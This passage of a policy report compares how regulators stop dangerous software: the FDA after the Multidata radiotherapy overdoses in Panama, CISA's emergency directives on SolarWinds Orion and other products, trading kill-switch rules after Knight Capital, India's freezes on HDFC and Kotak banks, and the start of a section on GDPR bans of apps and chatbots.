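A radiotherapy machine aims its beam at a tumour from several directions, and staff place shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue. At the National Oncology Institute in Panama, physicists traced the outline of each block on a tablet connected to the computer and entered how much radiation the block let through. The planning software then calculated how the dose would spread through the body and how long each beam should stay on.

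The program allowed only four blocks per beam when it mapped the dose in this way. One of the doctors wanted maps for beams with five, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001). At first the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few percent too low. In August 2000 they found what looked like a better method. They entered all the blocks as if they were one, tracing the inner edges in one loop and the outer edges in a second.

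The program accepted this without a warning and drew the blocks in the right places. But in the IAEA's tests, when both loops ran in the same direction, the program calculated half the correct dose at a depth of 10 centimetres, and so twice the time needed to deliver the prescribed dose. If the second loop ran the other way, the time was essentially correct. Users had no reason to expect this, because the manual stated that the direction of an outline made no difference.

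Multidata traced the error to outlines that cross themselves. In a letter to customers that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reprinted in November 2001, the company warned that such outlines could produce treatment times 50 to 500 percent higher than expected. Its explanation fits the IAEA's tests, because a line that goes round twice in the same direction has to cross itself before it closes, while a line that doubles back does not. The error did not depend on the number of blocks, and the IAEA reproduced it with one small block in a corner of the beam.

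The hospital treated 28 patients for the wrong length of time before its physicists found the problem in March 2001. The FDA put the overdoses at 20 to 100 percent. By the time the IAEA's team visited in late May, eight of the patients had died, at least five of them probably because of the radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

### Faults in the program and in its use

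The IAEA did not assign responsibility, but it found causes on both sides. The hospital had adopted the new method without testing it. Two physicists checked that the numbers on each chart matched the printout, but nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand. When doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhoea in some patients in November 2000, the physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong. Outside auditors tested the program in February 2001, while the overdoses were still going on, but nobody had told them about the new way of entering blocks. They measured doses within 2.1 percent of the prescribed ones.

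The IAEA criticised the program for giving no warning and for showing a reassuring picture of the blocks. It also criticised the manual for not explaining clearly how to trace the blocks, though the manual did include an instruction to verify every result independently.

Either a hand calculation or a warning on the screen would probably have prevented the deaths. The warning would have been more reliable, because it would have protected every hospital that used the program, however busy its staff. In Panama, the staff were treating 70 to 80 patients a day, many of them in the evening with only a technologist present.

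Multidata at first relied on its users, as the FAA had relied on pilots after the Lion Air crash. In June 2001 it wrote to customers that it could not yet reproduce the error, and urged them to follow the manual and check their results. In August it described the error and announced an update, still in testing, that would reject outlines that crossed themselves. Multidata did not tell hospitals to stop using the program in either letter, and neither did the FDA, which advised them to verify treatment plans independently. There was a case for this advice. Radiotherapy lasts weeks, so switching off the planning program could interrupt patients' treatment, and a hospital that checks every result can catch the error. But the hospital in Panama already had much the same advice in its manual.

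### Why the FDA had power over a program

US law treats a product as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat a medical condition, or to affect the body's structure or function. Software can meet that definition without any hardware. *Center for Devices and Radiological Health 2003*, the FDA's record of its enforcement that year, includes a warning to another software maker, Vision Chips, whose programs stored and reported ultrasound results. The FDA held the company to the same manufacturing rules as makers of wheelchairs and catheters.

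The definition depends on intended use, and the FDA does not just accept the maker's word about that. Also in 2003, it warned Applied Imaging over an automated microscope labelled "research use only", because the company's brochures and website promoted it for medical purposes. By the same reasoning, a disclaimer would probably not exempt a company that advertised a chatbot for diagnosis. It would be harder for the FDA to regulate a chatbot that its maker never promotes for medical use, even if many patients consult it.

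### The decree of 2003

The FDA began finding faults at Multidata long before Panama. It inspected the company several times between April 1993 and September 2001 and found persistent faults in its manufacturing practices each time. At the last inspection before the decree, officials found that Multidata had not properly controlled the design of its planning software or followed procedures for investigating complaints. It had also failed to find the root cause of code problems brought to its attention, and had not promptly reported that its products might have contributed to deaths.

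On 7 May 2003, more than two years after the hospital found the error, the FDA announced a consent decree of permanent injunction, a court order that the company had agreed to. The FDA's complaints were mostly about manufacturing and reporting, so it probably did not need to settle how much the program was to blame for what happened in Panama. That made the order easier to justify but dependent on years of inspections, which an authority would not have time for if it had to stop a dangerous program within a day.

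The decree barred Multidata from making and distributing radiotherapy devices until it satisfied the FDA. Dickinson (2003), in *FDA Targets Device GMPs in Consent Decree*, set out the conditions for resuming:

- An outside expert had to inspect the company, evaluate the quality of the code in all its software products and certify to the FDA that it had corrected the violations.
- The FDA could then inspect the company itself, and planned to give its answer within 60 days of finishing.
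- Multidata could sell each program once the expert had certified it and the FDA had given written notice, even if its other programs were not ready.

These conditions for the company's return to the market are much clearer than those California later set for Cruise. But the decree was a ban on supply and did not ground the programs already in hospitals. As Dickinson describes it, the FDA could order a recall only if Multidata failed to comply, and no term required hospitals to switch anything off.

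Multidata had begun a recall of the planning software in September 2001 and finished it in early 2003. A recall can mean a correction, so this one may have consisted of the promised update. If so, the copies in hospitals no longer had the fault that killed patients in Panama. Some copies seem to have stayed in use abroad. *Overdose problem associated with treatment planning software for high energy Photon's*, published in an Egyptian cancer journal in 2007, compared the doses that Multidata's software calculated with measured doses.

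The ban on supply did not hold completely either. Fornell (2016) reported that FDA inspectors had found Multidata making and distributing devices in violation of the decree. For example, it had been replacing customers' water phantoms (tanks of water that hospitals use to measure a beam's dose) with newer models. In March 2016 the FDA ordered the company to stop all such work, and Multidata closed down. That October the FDA urged hospitals to stop using all Multidata devices and dispose of them. Thirteen years after the decree, the agency did not know how many were still in use. It knew of no reports of harm from them since 2003, but it had never reviewed at least two of the products.

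### A recall power last used in 1992

The FDA has a power that comes closer to grounding. If it finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it can order the maker to stop distributing the device immediately and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. The maker can ask for a hearing, after which the FDA either withdraws the order or extends it to a recall.

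Congress granted this power in 1990. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, lists four times the FDA has used it, none since 1992: against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. All 3,934 device recalls between October 2019 and September 2024 were voluntary, and manufacturers had identified the problem themselves in 96 percent of them. Injunctions are also rare. In the fiscal year of the Multidata decree, there were 22 injunctions and 4,627 recalls across everything the FDA regulates, according to its *Enforcement Story Statistics 2003*.

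The FDA rarely orders recalls, partly because manufacturers nearly always start one first and partly because, as MedTech Dive reported, the process takes many steps and a lot of time. The threat of an order may still encourage companies to act, but the FDA has less control over a voluntary recall. Officials told the GAO that they cannot make a manufacturer follow their recommendations for carrying one out.

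Even a mandatory order applies to the companies that make and supply the device. Hospitals receive only a notice that they should stop using it, whereas an airline breaks the law if it flies a grounded aircraft. This difference matters much more for installed software such as Multidata's than for hosted programs.

### Health software outside the FDA's reach

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act put some medical software beyond these powers by removing it from the legal definition of a device. This includes some programs that help doctors make decisions, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. A decision-support program must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not be intended to process or analyse medical images or certain signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so a modern planning program that works from a patient's scans would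 remain a device. It must also let health professionals review the basis for its recommendations so that they need not rely primarily on the software, although, as in Panama, people who can check a result often don't.

In January 2026, the FDA loosened its policy on programs that give a doctor only one recommendation. It will now generally not enforce device rules against such a program if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

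On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on low-risk wellness products. Its commissioner presented the two documents as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither specifically mentions AI. The FDA issued both without asking for public comment. A day later it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software as a medical device, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*.

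A decision not to enforce the rules doesn't change a program's legal status. If a tool that gives a single recommendation began to harm patients, the FDA could still treat it as a device and order its maker to stop supplying it. But the agency could not use its device powers against a program that meets all four conditions in the Cures Act, because Congress has decided that such a program is not a device.

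## SolarWinds Orion: the US order to disconnect a program within a day

The FDA stopped Multidata from selling its software but did not stop hospitals from using it. By contrast, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of the government's civilian networks, can order federal agencies to stop using a program but cannot order its maker to stop selling it.

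CISA used this power on 13 December 2020 against Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. It told civilian agencies to disconnect the program immediately and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. Orion did not control any physical machinery, so the order grounded software rather than a machine, though it applied only within the government.

### How an update let intruders in

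Administrators use Orion to monitor and manage a network from one place. To do this, the program must connect to many other machines, and it stores passwords. An intruder who controls Orion can therefore see much of the network and may be able to log in to its other machines.

Hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service had gained secret access to the process by which SolarWinds built Orion. They added malicious code to several versions, which customers then installed as ordinary updates. CISA's technical guidance describes roughly how the intrusion worked:

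1. A tampered copy contacted an internet address that the hackers controlled, which told them it was running.
2. On networks that interested them, the reply usually directed the copy to a second server, from which they could send it commands.
3. The hackers then used privileged accounts to copy sensitive data, and they left back doors so that they could return, according to CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*.

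SC Media's *Disconnect or power down* recounts that CISA issued its order on a Sunday evening, after Reuters reported that hackers had taken data from the Treasury and a Commerce Department agency.

SolarWinds was already working on a patch, but CISA called disconnection the only known way to limit the danger and forbade agencies to reinstall Orion with any patch until it gave further guidance. Replacing the malicious code with a patch would not remove accounts and back doors that the hackers had created elsewhere in the network. The patch would also come from a company whose build process the hackers had penetrated. CISA did not mention this second problem in the original order, but three weeks later it warned that the hackers probably knew Orion's code well enough to find other flaws.

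### The order of 13 December

The order was issued under section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which allows an emergency directive when a "known or reasonably suspected" threat seriously endangers an agency's information security. The directive may require "any lawful action with respect to the operation of the information system", and another section obliges agencies to comply. Congress granted the power in 2015, and the Orion order was the fifth emergency directive issued under it, according to CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise*.

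Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, closer to the one China and EASA used to ground the 737 MAX than to the one the FAA applied. CISA did not need to rely on it, because hackers were already exploiting Orion.

CISA's order, *ED 21-01*, mainly required agencies to disconnect or power down Orion versions 2019.4 through 2020.2.1 HF1. Agencies also had to block outside traffic to and from any machine where they had installed Orion, and remove any accounts the hackers controlled. By noon on Monday, they had to report whether they had found certain malicious files. Each department's chief information officer had to attest that the affected devices were off or disconnected.

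Switching a computer off erases its working memory, which may hold traces of what an intruder did. CISA therefore told agencies with the necessary skills to copy the memory before disconnecting anything. It later explained that, for agencies that could collect the evidence or were looking for someone who could, "disconnected" meant off the network but still powered on. Any authority that orders a dangerous program stopped risks losing evidence in the same way if the shutdown is hasty.

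Five days later, CISA reported that only five versions contained the malicious code. Its *Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance* (2020) allowed agencies to keep running other versions if they updated them. The first order had therefore stopped some clean copies as well as the tampered ones. That was a reasonable trade-off for acting before CISA knew which versions were dangerous, and CISA corrected the order's scope within a week.

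### Conditions for reconnecting

On 6 January 2021, CISA set out when agencies could use Orion again. The answer depended on what had happened in each network as well as on the version:

- A network that had never run a tampered version could use Orion after updating it to version 2020.2.1 HF2 or later.
- If an agency had run a tampered version but a forensic investigation found nothing beyond the first contact with the hackers' address, it could rebuild Orion after reporting its findings to CISA.
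- If there was evidence that the hackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA, which could attach conditions specific to that network.

Agencies that rebuilt Orion had to install it on a fresh operating system and change every password it had used. All agencies running it had to block its access to the public internet, keep its logs for at least 180 days, and install future updates within 48 hours of release.

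The National Security Agency examined the new version and verified that the malicious code was gone, so agencies did not have to rely on SolarWinds' assurance. But CISA never declared Orion safe. It warned that even the new version might carry some risk, and left each agency to decide whether to accept that risk. The FAA, by contrast, in effect declared the 737 MAX safe when it approved the redesign.

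Disconnecting Orion did not remove hackers who were already inside a network. CISA also had evidence that they had entered some networks by other routes. In April 2021 it gave agencies with signs of deeper intrusion until 16 July to carry out a detailed plan for finding and evicting the hackers. The directive stayed in force for five years, until CISA closed it along with nine others in January 2026, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Closes 10 Emergency Directives as Vulnerability Catalog Takes Over* reports.

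### Ivanti's remote-access products

In 2024, CISA also ordered agencies to disconnect two products from the software company Ivanti. One, Connect Secure, lets staff reach their office network from outside. On 19 January, after attackers began exploiting flaws in the products, CISA (2024) told agencies to apply temporary protections, remove any compromised products and install updates within 48 hours of their release.

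Some attackers got around the temporary protections and hid their traces well enough to make a tool for detecting tampering less useful. On 31 January, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect every copy by 11:59 p.m. on 2 February. Federal News Network reported that agencies had "just over 24 hours" left when it published the news.

As with the 737 MAX, the regulator first tried a partial measure, which failed. CISA moved to a full measure in 12 days, while the FAA took four months. Computer attacks leave evidence continually, so a regulator can learn that a safeguard is failing without waiting for a second disaster.

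The Ivanti products could return to service much sooner than the 737 MAX did. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to factory-reset each device, rebuild it with a supported software version, and replace its passwords, keys and certificates. It required agencies to report these steps but did not make them wait for CISA's approval. As with the A320, a usable replacement already existed, so a device might be offline only as long as the work took.

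### The directives of 2025 and 2026

CISA's more recent emergency directives have relied more on repairs than on disconnection. In August 2025 it ordered agencies to fix a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software, although it knew of no attacks exploiting the flaw. In October it issued another directive for products from the networking company F5.

The strictest of these orders, issued in September 2025, covered Cisco firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network. Attackers had learned to alter a firewall's permanent memory so that their code could survive a restart or an upgrade. CISA's *ED 25-03* gave agencies about a day to test their public-facing devices and required them to disconnect any compromised device immediately, without switching it off. Agencies also had five days to permanently retire the models that Cisco would no longer support. An agency that needed such a device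 for a critical mission could keep it temporarily if it installed the latest updates, explained the need to CISA and planned for the device's removal.

The latest emergency directive appears to be the one issued on 25 February 2026, which covers Cisco software that manages networks spread over many sites. Agencies had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to install updates, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). If they found that an attacker had gained full control of a system, they had to rebuild it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws*.

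CISA now handles many urgent flaws through a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Civilian agencies must repair anything in the catalogue, typically within three weeks, but the deadline can be much shorter. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that on Monday 26 October 2026, CISA added two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most of the world's websites, and gave agencies until Thursday to patch them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, a note from the law firm Wiley, describes a 2026 directive that will make three days the standard limit for the most dangerous flaws. Faster patching should reduce the need to disconnect products, but it would not have solved the problem with Orion, where the danger arrived in an update.

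### Compliance and cost

CISA checked compliance with the Orion order mainly by having agencies' own officials attest to it. When it closed the directive, CISA judged that the order had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete, according to The Record's *CISA sunsets 10 emergency directives thanks to evolution of exploited vulnerabilities catalog*. CISA was judging its own order, and its assessment does not show how many departments met the deadline of noon on Monday.

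Compliance is better documented for binding operational directives, a less urgent kind of order. In December 2024, CISA used one to require safer settings in agencies' cloud software, such as a second login step. Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that 88 of 102 agencies missed the June 2025 deadline and 78 still did not comply the following February. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies carry out such directives fully and on time.

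Agencies have a legal duty to comply, but CISA has no enforcement power like the FAA's to fine each flight or the California police's to impound a driverless car. Compliance with emergency directives is probably better than these figures suggest, because unplugging one program is easier than changing dozens of settings, and officials who have just learned of Russian spies in their networks have a strong reason to hurry. Still, given the inspector general's findings, the attestations are weak evidence that every agency obeyed.

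The cost of the Orion order is also uncertain, and CISA put no figure in its directive. The main loss was probably information, since agencies used Orion to watch their networks and had to disconnect it just when they needed to search those networks for intruders. In January 2021, CISA advised agencies to weigh the remaining risk of running Orion against its value for "network visibility". The Cisco order of 2025 addressed such losses more directly, with an exception for critical missions that let agencies lawfully keep running devices they could not do without.

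### Who had to obey

The Orion order had every part of an aviation grounding. CISA used a standing power, acted on a technical danger, named the affected versions and set a deadline. It also required a report and later explained how to reconnect. The order was addressed to the agencies that used Orion, just as an airworthiness directive binds the airlines that fly an aircraft.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for every American airline, but CISA's order could bind only federal civilian agencies. Its directives do not apply to military or intelligence systems. Companies, hospitals and state governments could lawfully keep running the tampered versions, even though the hackers had also used Orion to break into private organisations. CISA's acting director could only "urge all our partners" outside the government to protect themselves (Edwards, 2020, *CISA Warns Agencies of SolarWinds Orion Compromise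 via Emergency Directive*). The order placed no duty on SolarWinds, which published its own advisory directing customers to updated versions.

CISA's power therefore resembles an employer's control over its office computers more than a regulator's control over an industry. That probably makes the power easier to use, because CISA does not have to suspend a licence or justify the order to a maker that wants to keep its product on the market. It also limits what the Orion case can prove, because a government that can switch off its own software may have no power to switch off software that others run.

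The power does extend to private companies that run systems for an agency. After the February 2026 directive, FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, wrote to every provider in its marketplace. *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (FedRAMP, 2026) instructs providers to complete all required actions and report by CISA's deadline. If a provider serves private customers from the same systems, its repairs also protect those customers.

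CISA could probably use the same power to make civilian agencies disconnect an AI agent that was leaking their data. It would find it harder to act against a chatbot that gave civil servants dangerous medical advice, because the law requires a threat to information security. In either case, the public could keep using the product.

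## Trading and banking software: required off switches and frozen digital launches

Unlike CISA, which could not make private companies disconnect Orion, financial supervisors can restrict what private companies do with their software. Stockbrokers and banks need official permission to do business and must follow their supervisor's rules to keep it. US and EU rules require firms that trade by computer to be able to block or cancel their programs' orders. India's central bank has gone further and ordered two large banks to stop adding digital products or customers until they repaired their systems.

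A trading program is pure software, because it only sends and cancels orders. It can still do a lot of damage before anyone works out what is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2012. On 1 August that year, one of its programs began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later traced the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

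The program, called SMARS, took customers' orders and passed them to exchanges and other trading venues, often in smaller pieces. It still contained an old function called Power Peg. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold all the shares in a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

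In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the programme opened on 1 August, the seven servers handled their orders correctly. The setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold.

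SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

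### No procedure for stopping it

In the SEC's account, no regulator or exchange stopped the program. Knight stopped it, and only after several failures of its own.

From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 automatic emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but the account collected trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits that Knight had set, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

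Knight's engineers then looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. That left those servers with the old code that was causing the fault on the eighth, and they began to malfunction too. Going back to an earlier version had been a quick and safe repair for the A320, but only because Airbus knew that the earlier version did not have the fault.

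The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market." One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically if they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had no similar control.

An authority probably could not have done better on the day. The first orders against the 737 MAX and Orion set deadlines in hours, but Knight lost more than $10 million a minute while SMARS ran. Before 10:15 a.m., a regulator would have had to notice the trades, trace them to one firm, decide that they were a mistake and reach someone who could shut the system down.

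More than fourteen months later, Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software and how it responded to incidents. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### The American rule: block the order before it leaves

The market access rule, 15c3-5, dates from November 2010, so it already applied to Knight. It covers brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange or a similar venue, and brokers that let customers do so. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or similarity to earlier orders suggests a mistake. Automated controls of this kind can act as fast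 as the program they restrain.

The Knight account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working connection would probably have cut SMARS off within moments, before anyone at the firm knew there was a problem.

The rule puts these controls under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker that provides the access may adjust the financial limits during the day, so neither a customer who is losing money nor a sister company of the broker can raise them. The broker may use tools supplied by an exchange if it operates them itself.

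The rule does not give the SEC its own off switch, so the agency has to rely on each firm to build and check its controls. Knight did this badly. In 2011, its compliance department concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight's chief executive had to certify compliance every year, but in March 2012 he signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply. He did not notice that the rule required something different.

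Knight had also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million when the market opened. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could fail in similar ways. Legally requiring an off switch achieves little if the only people who examine it have already decided that it works.

### Europe's cancellation switch

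The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at any trading venue. A trader in effect asked the EU's markets authority, ESMA, whether this meant a single button for every kind of asset and every client. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) restated the duty as an ability to pull any or all outstanding orders at once in an emergency. Some bills would require AI developers to have a comparable shutdown capability.

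Several other duties make the switch usable. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind every order, information that Knight's staff lacked. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or be able at all times to contact someone who does, because a trader may be reluctant to switch off a program that might still make money. Every year the firm must test whether the switch and its other controls would work at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

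The switch cancels orders that nobody has yet accepted, but it does not stop the program that sends them. It cannot undo a completed trade, and a program like SMARS could send new orders a moment later. Knight's orders became trades so fast that cancelling the rest would have saved little unless someone also shut SMARS down. The EU rules separately require firms to test, before using an algorithm, that they can switch it off in a stressed market if necessary.

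If a firm cannot stop its own orders, others may be able to. A broker that lets clients trade under its name must be able to block or cancel their orders, as the European Commission specifies. The exchange or other venue has a switch too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires venues to be able to cancel a member's waiting orders in three situations:

- The member asks because a technical failure prevents it from deleting them.
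- The order book contains duplicate orders sent in error.
- The venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

A venue must also be able to suspend a member's or trader's access, either on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or the firm that settles the member's trades. In some cases the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, can also request a suspension.

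When a trading venue suspends a member at a regulator's request, the effect is close to a grounding. The firm could keep running its program, but the program would have no market to trade in, much as a disconnected copy of Orion had no network to watch. The venue can act without the firm's cooperation, but a suspension may also stop the firm's other programs and its human traders. Stopping a firm that trades on several venues would require all of them to act. Each venue sees only the orders it receives, so one that received a small share of erroneous orders like Knight's might not recognise the mistake.

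### An order against one algorithm

A German act on high-frequency trading, in the text published by the derivatives exchange Eurex, gives the authority that supervises an exchange the narrower power to forbid the use of an algorithmic trading strategy. The authority can also demand a description of the strategy, the limits on it and the systems that run it. *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014), from Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, lists the change among the amendments to the supervisors' powers under the Stock Exchange Act.

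On paper, the German provision is closer to an airworthiness directive for pure software than anything in the American rule. It targets a way of trading, and the firm can keep running its other programs. But it shows only that a regulator can legally order one algorithm to stop. The Knight case is not an example of such an order, because the SEC punished the firm afterwards. A ban on a strategy is also harder to apply than the A320 directive's ban on one named version, because a trading firm can rewrite its program overnight and the authority would have to decide whether the new version still used the forbidden strategy.

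The EU is still working out how its supervisors should apply the trading rules. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published guidance for national regulators on areas where their practices had diverged, including pre-trade controls and algorithm testing. The guidance also touches on AI, which trading firms increasingly use.

### India's freezes on HDFC and Kotak

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, has dealt with repeated outages at HDFC Bank, the country's largest private bank. Over two years, the outages disrupted the bank's online banking, mobile banking and payments. On 21 November 2020, a power failure at its main data centre took down internet banking and payments again.

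On 2 December 2020 the Reserve Bank of India ordered HDFC Bank to temporarily stop signing up new credit card customers and to halt all launches under its Digital 2.0 programme, along with other planned applications meant to bring in business, according to the bank's *Form 6-K* (2020), a notice to its American investors. The bank's board also had to examine the lapses and decide who was accountable. HDFC said it expected no effect on its existing cards and digital services.

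The Reserve Bank then appointed an outside IT firm to audit all of HDFC Bank's systems at the bank's expense, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Appoints External Auditor To Review HDFC Bank’s IT System*. On 17 August 2021 it allowed new credit cards again but kept the bar on digital launches, according to BloombergQuint's *HDFC Bank Can Start Issuing Credit Cards Again As RBI Eases Restrictions* (2021). BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts All Restrictions Placed On HDFC Bank* attributes that first step to the audit report. A letter dated 11 March 2022, fifteen months after the order, ended the remaining restrictions, according to HDFC Bank's *RBI lifts restrictions on Digital 2.0* (2022).

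Kotak Mahindra Bank received a similar order on 24 April 2024. It had to immediately stop taking on new customers through its website and app, and stop issuing new credit cards. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Supervisory Action against Kotak Mahindra Bank Limited* (2024), inspections in two consecutive years had found serious weaknesses in how the bank installed software patches, controlled access to its systems, protected data and prepared for disasters. The bank had then reported corrections that were "either inadequate, incorrect or not sustained". Its main banking system and digital channels had suffered frequent outages, the latest nine days before the order.

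To have the restrictions reviewed, Kotak had to commission an external audit with the Reserve Bank of India's prior approval and correct everything that the audit and the inspections had found. The Reserve Bank announced in *Removal of Supervisory Restrictions* (2025) on 12 February 2025 that it was satisfied and had lifted the restrictions, almost ten months after imposing them.

Neither order grounded the banks' software, because existing customers of both banks could keep using it despite its faults. Kotak's order explicitly required the bank to keep serving them.

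That was a sensible choice for this kind of danger. The Reserve Bank feared a long outage and had noticed that Kotak's fast-growing digital transactions were putting more load on weak systems. Keeping new customers out slowed the growth in load. Switching the app off would have caused the outage the Reserve Bank wanted to prevent. A freeze would do much less against a fault like Multidata's, which endangered the patients of existing customers.

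The freeze was also costly for HDFC. S&P Global reported that the bank, then India's biggest issuer of credit cards, lost market share after the order. BQ Prime found that things had not returned to normal even after the bank could issue cards again. That cost probably helps explain why a freeze can work where two years of what the Reserve Bank called "high-level engagement" with Kotak had not.

### Power over the firm

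The Reserve Bank acted against Kotak under section 35A of India's Banking Regulation Act, which let it direct the bank's business. It based its case on how the bank managed technology as a whole and did not have to show that any particular program was defective. The American and European trading rules similarly rely on a firm's relationship with its regulator or trading venue. Knight was a broker registered with the SEC, and a trading venue can suspend a member because the member trades there on the venue's terms.

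The relationship also gives the supervisor information. The Reserve Bank had inspected Kotak's systems for two years before it acted, whereas California's DMV had to ask Cruise for the rest of a video after the crash. The relationship makes defiance risky too, because a firm that ignores its supervisor may lose the right to trade or take deposits.

Financial firms buy much of their software from companies that may hold no financial licence. EU law keeps a trading firm fully responsible for programs it buys or has others run, and requires it to know enough about them to comply. A supervisor can therefore make the firms it oversees stop using a faulty program, even if it has no power over the program's maker.

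A supervisor might deal with AI in banking in the same way. If a bank's chatbot gave customers ruinous advice, the supervisor could probably make the bank switch it off, even if a foreign AI company owned the underlying model. But it could not make that company withdraw the model from a travel agency or a school. A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public usually needs no licence comparable to a bank's, so an authority that wants to shut the chatbot down has to find a law the company may have broken.

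## Apps and chatbots stopped in one country: Smittestopp, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

European regulators have used data protection law to stop chatbots. A chatbot company can hardly run its service without handling personal information, and a regulator can forbid it to handle that information. Italy's regulator did this in 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for four weeks. In 2020, Norway's regulator had threatened the same measure against a government app for tracing Covid-19 infections.

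Indonesia and Malaysia instead relied on online content rules when they blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in January 2026. Each of these measures applied in only one country.

### A ban on processing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies in Norway, which belongs to the European Economic Area. Article 58 gives each national data-protection authority powers ranging from a warning to "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". Processing means almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing and using it. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person.

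These definitions are so broad that a ban on processing personal data can amount to a ban on the program. A contact-tracing app does almost nothing except process such data. ChatGPT has to identify its account holders, and it receives whatever they type about themselves and others. If OpenAI may not process any of that data, it has little choice but to stop serving those users.

The order goes to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A foreign company can be a controller under the GDPR if it offers its service to people in the EU. Disobeying an order can cost it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

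The power protects people's rights over their data, not their safety in general, so a data-protection authority could not ban a chatbot merely because it explained how to make a poison.

### Norway's contact-tracing app

The Norwegian Institute of Public Health launched Smittestopp ("infection stop") on 16 April 2020. The app used Bluetooth and GPS to record where people went and whom they met, and sent the records to a central database. Healthcare IT News' *Norway contact tracing app temporarily banned* reported 1.6 million downloads and almost 600,000 active users in early June, in a country of about 5.4 million people.

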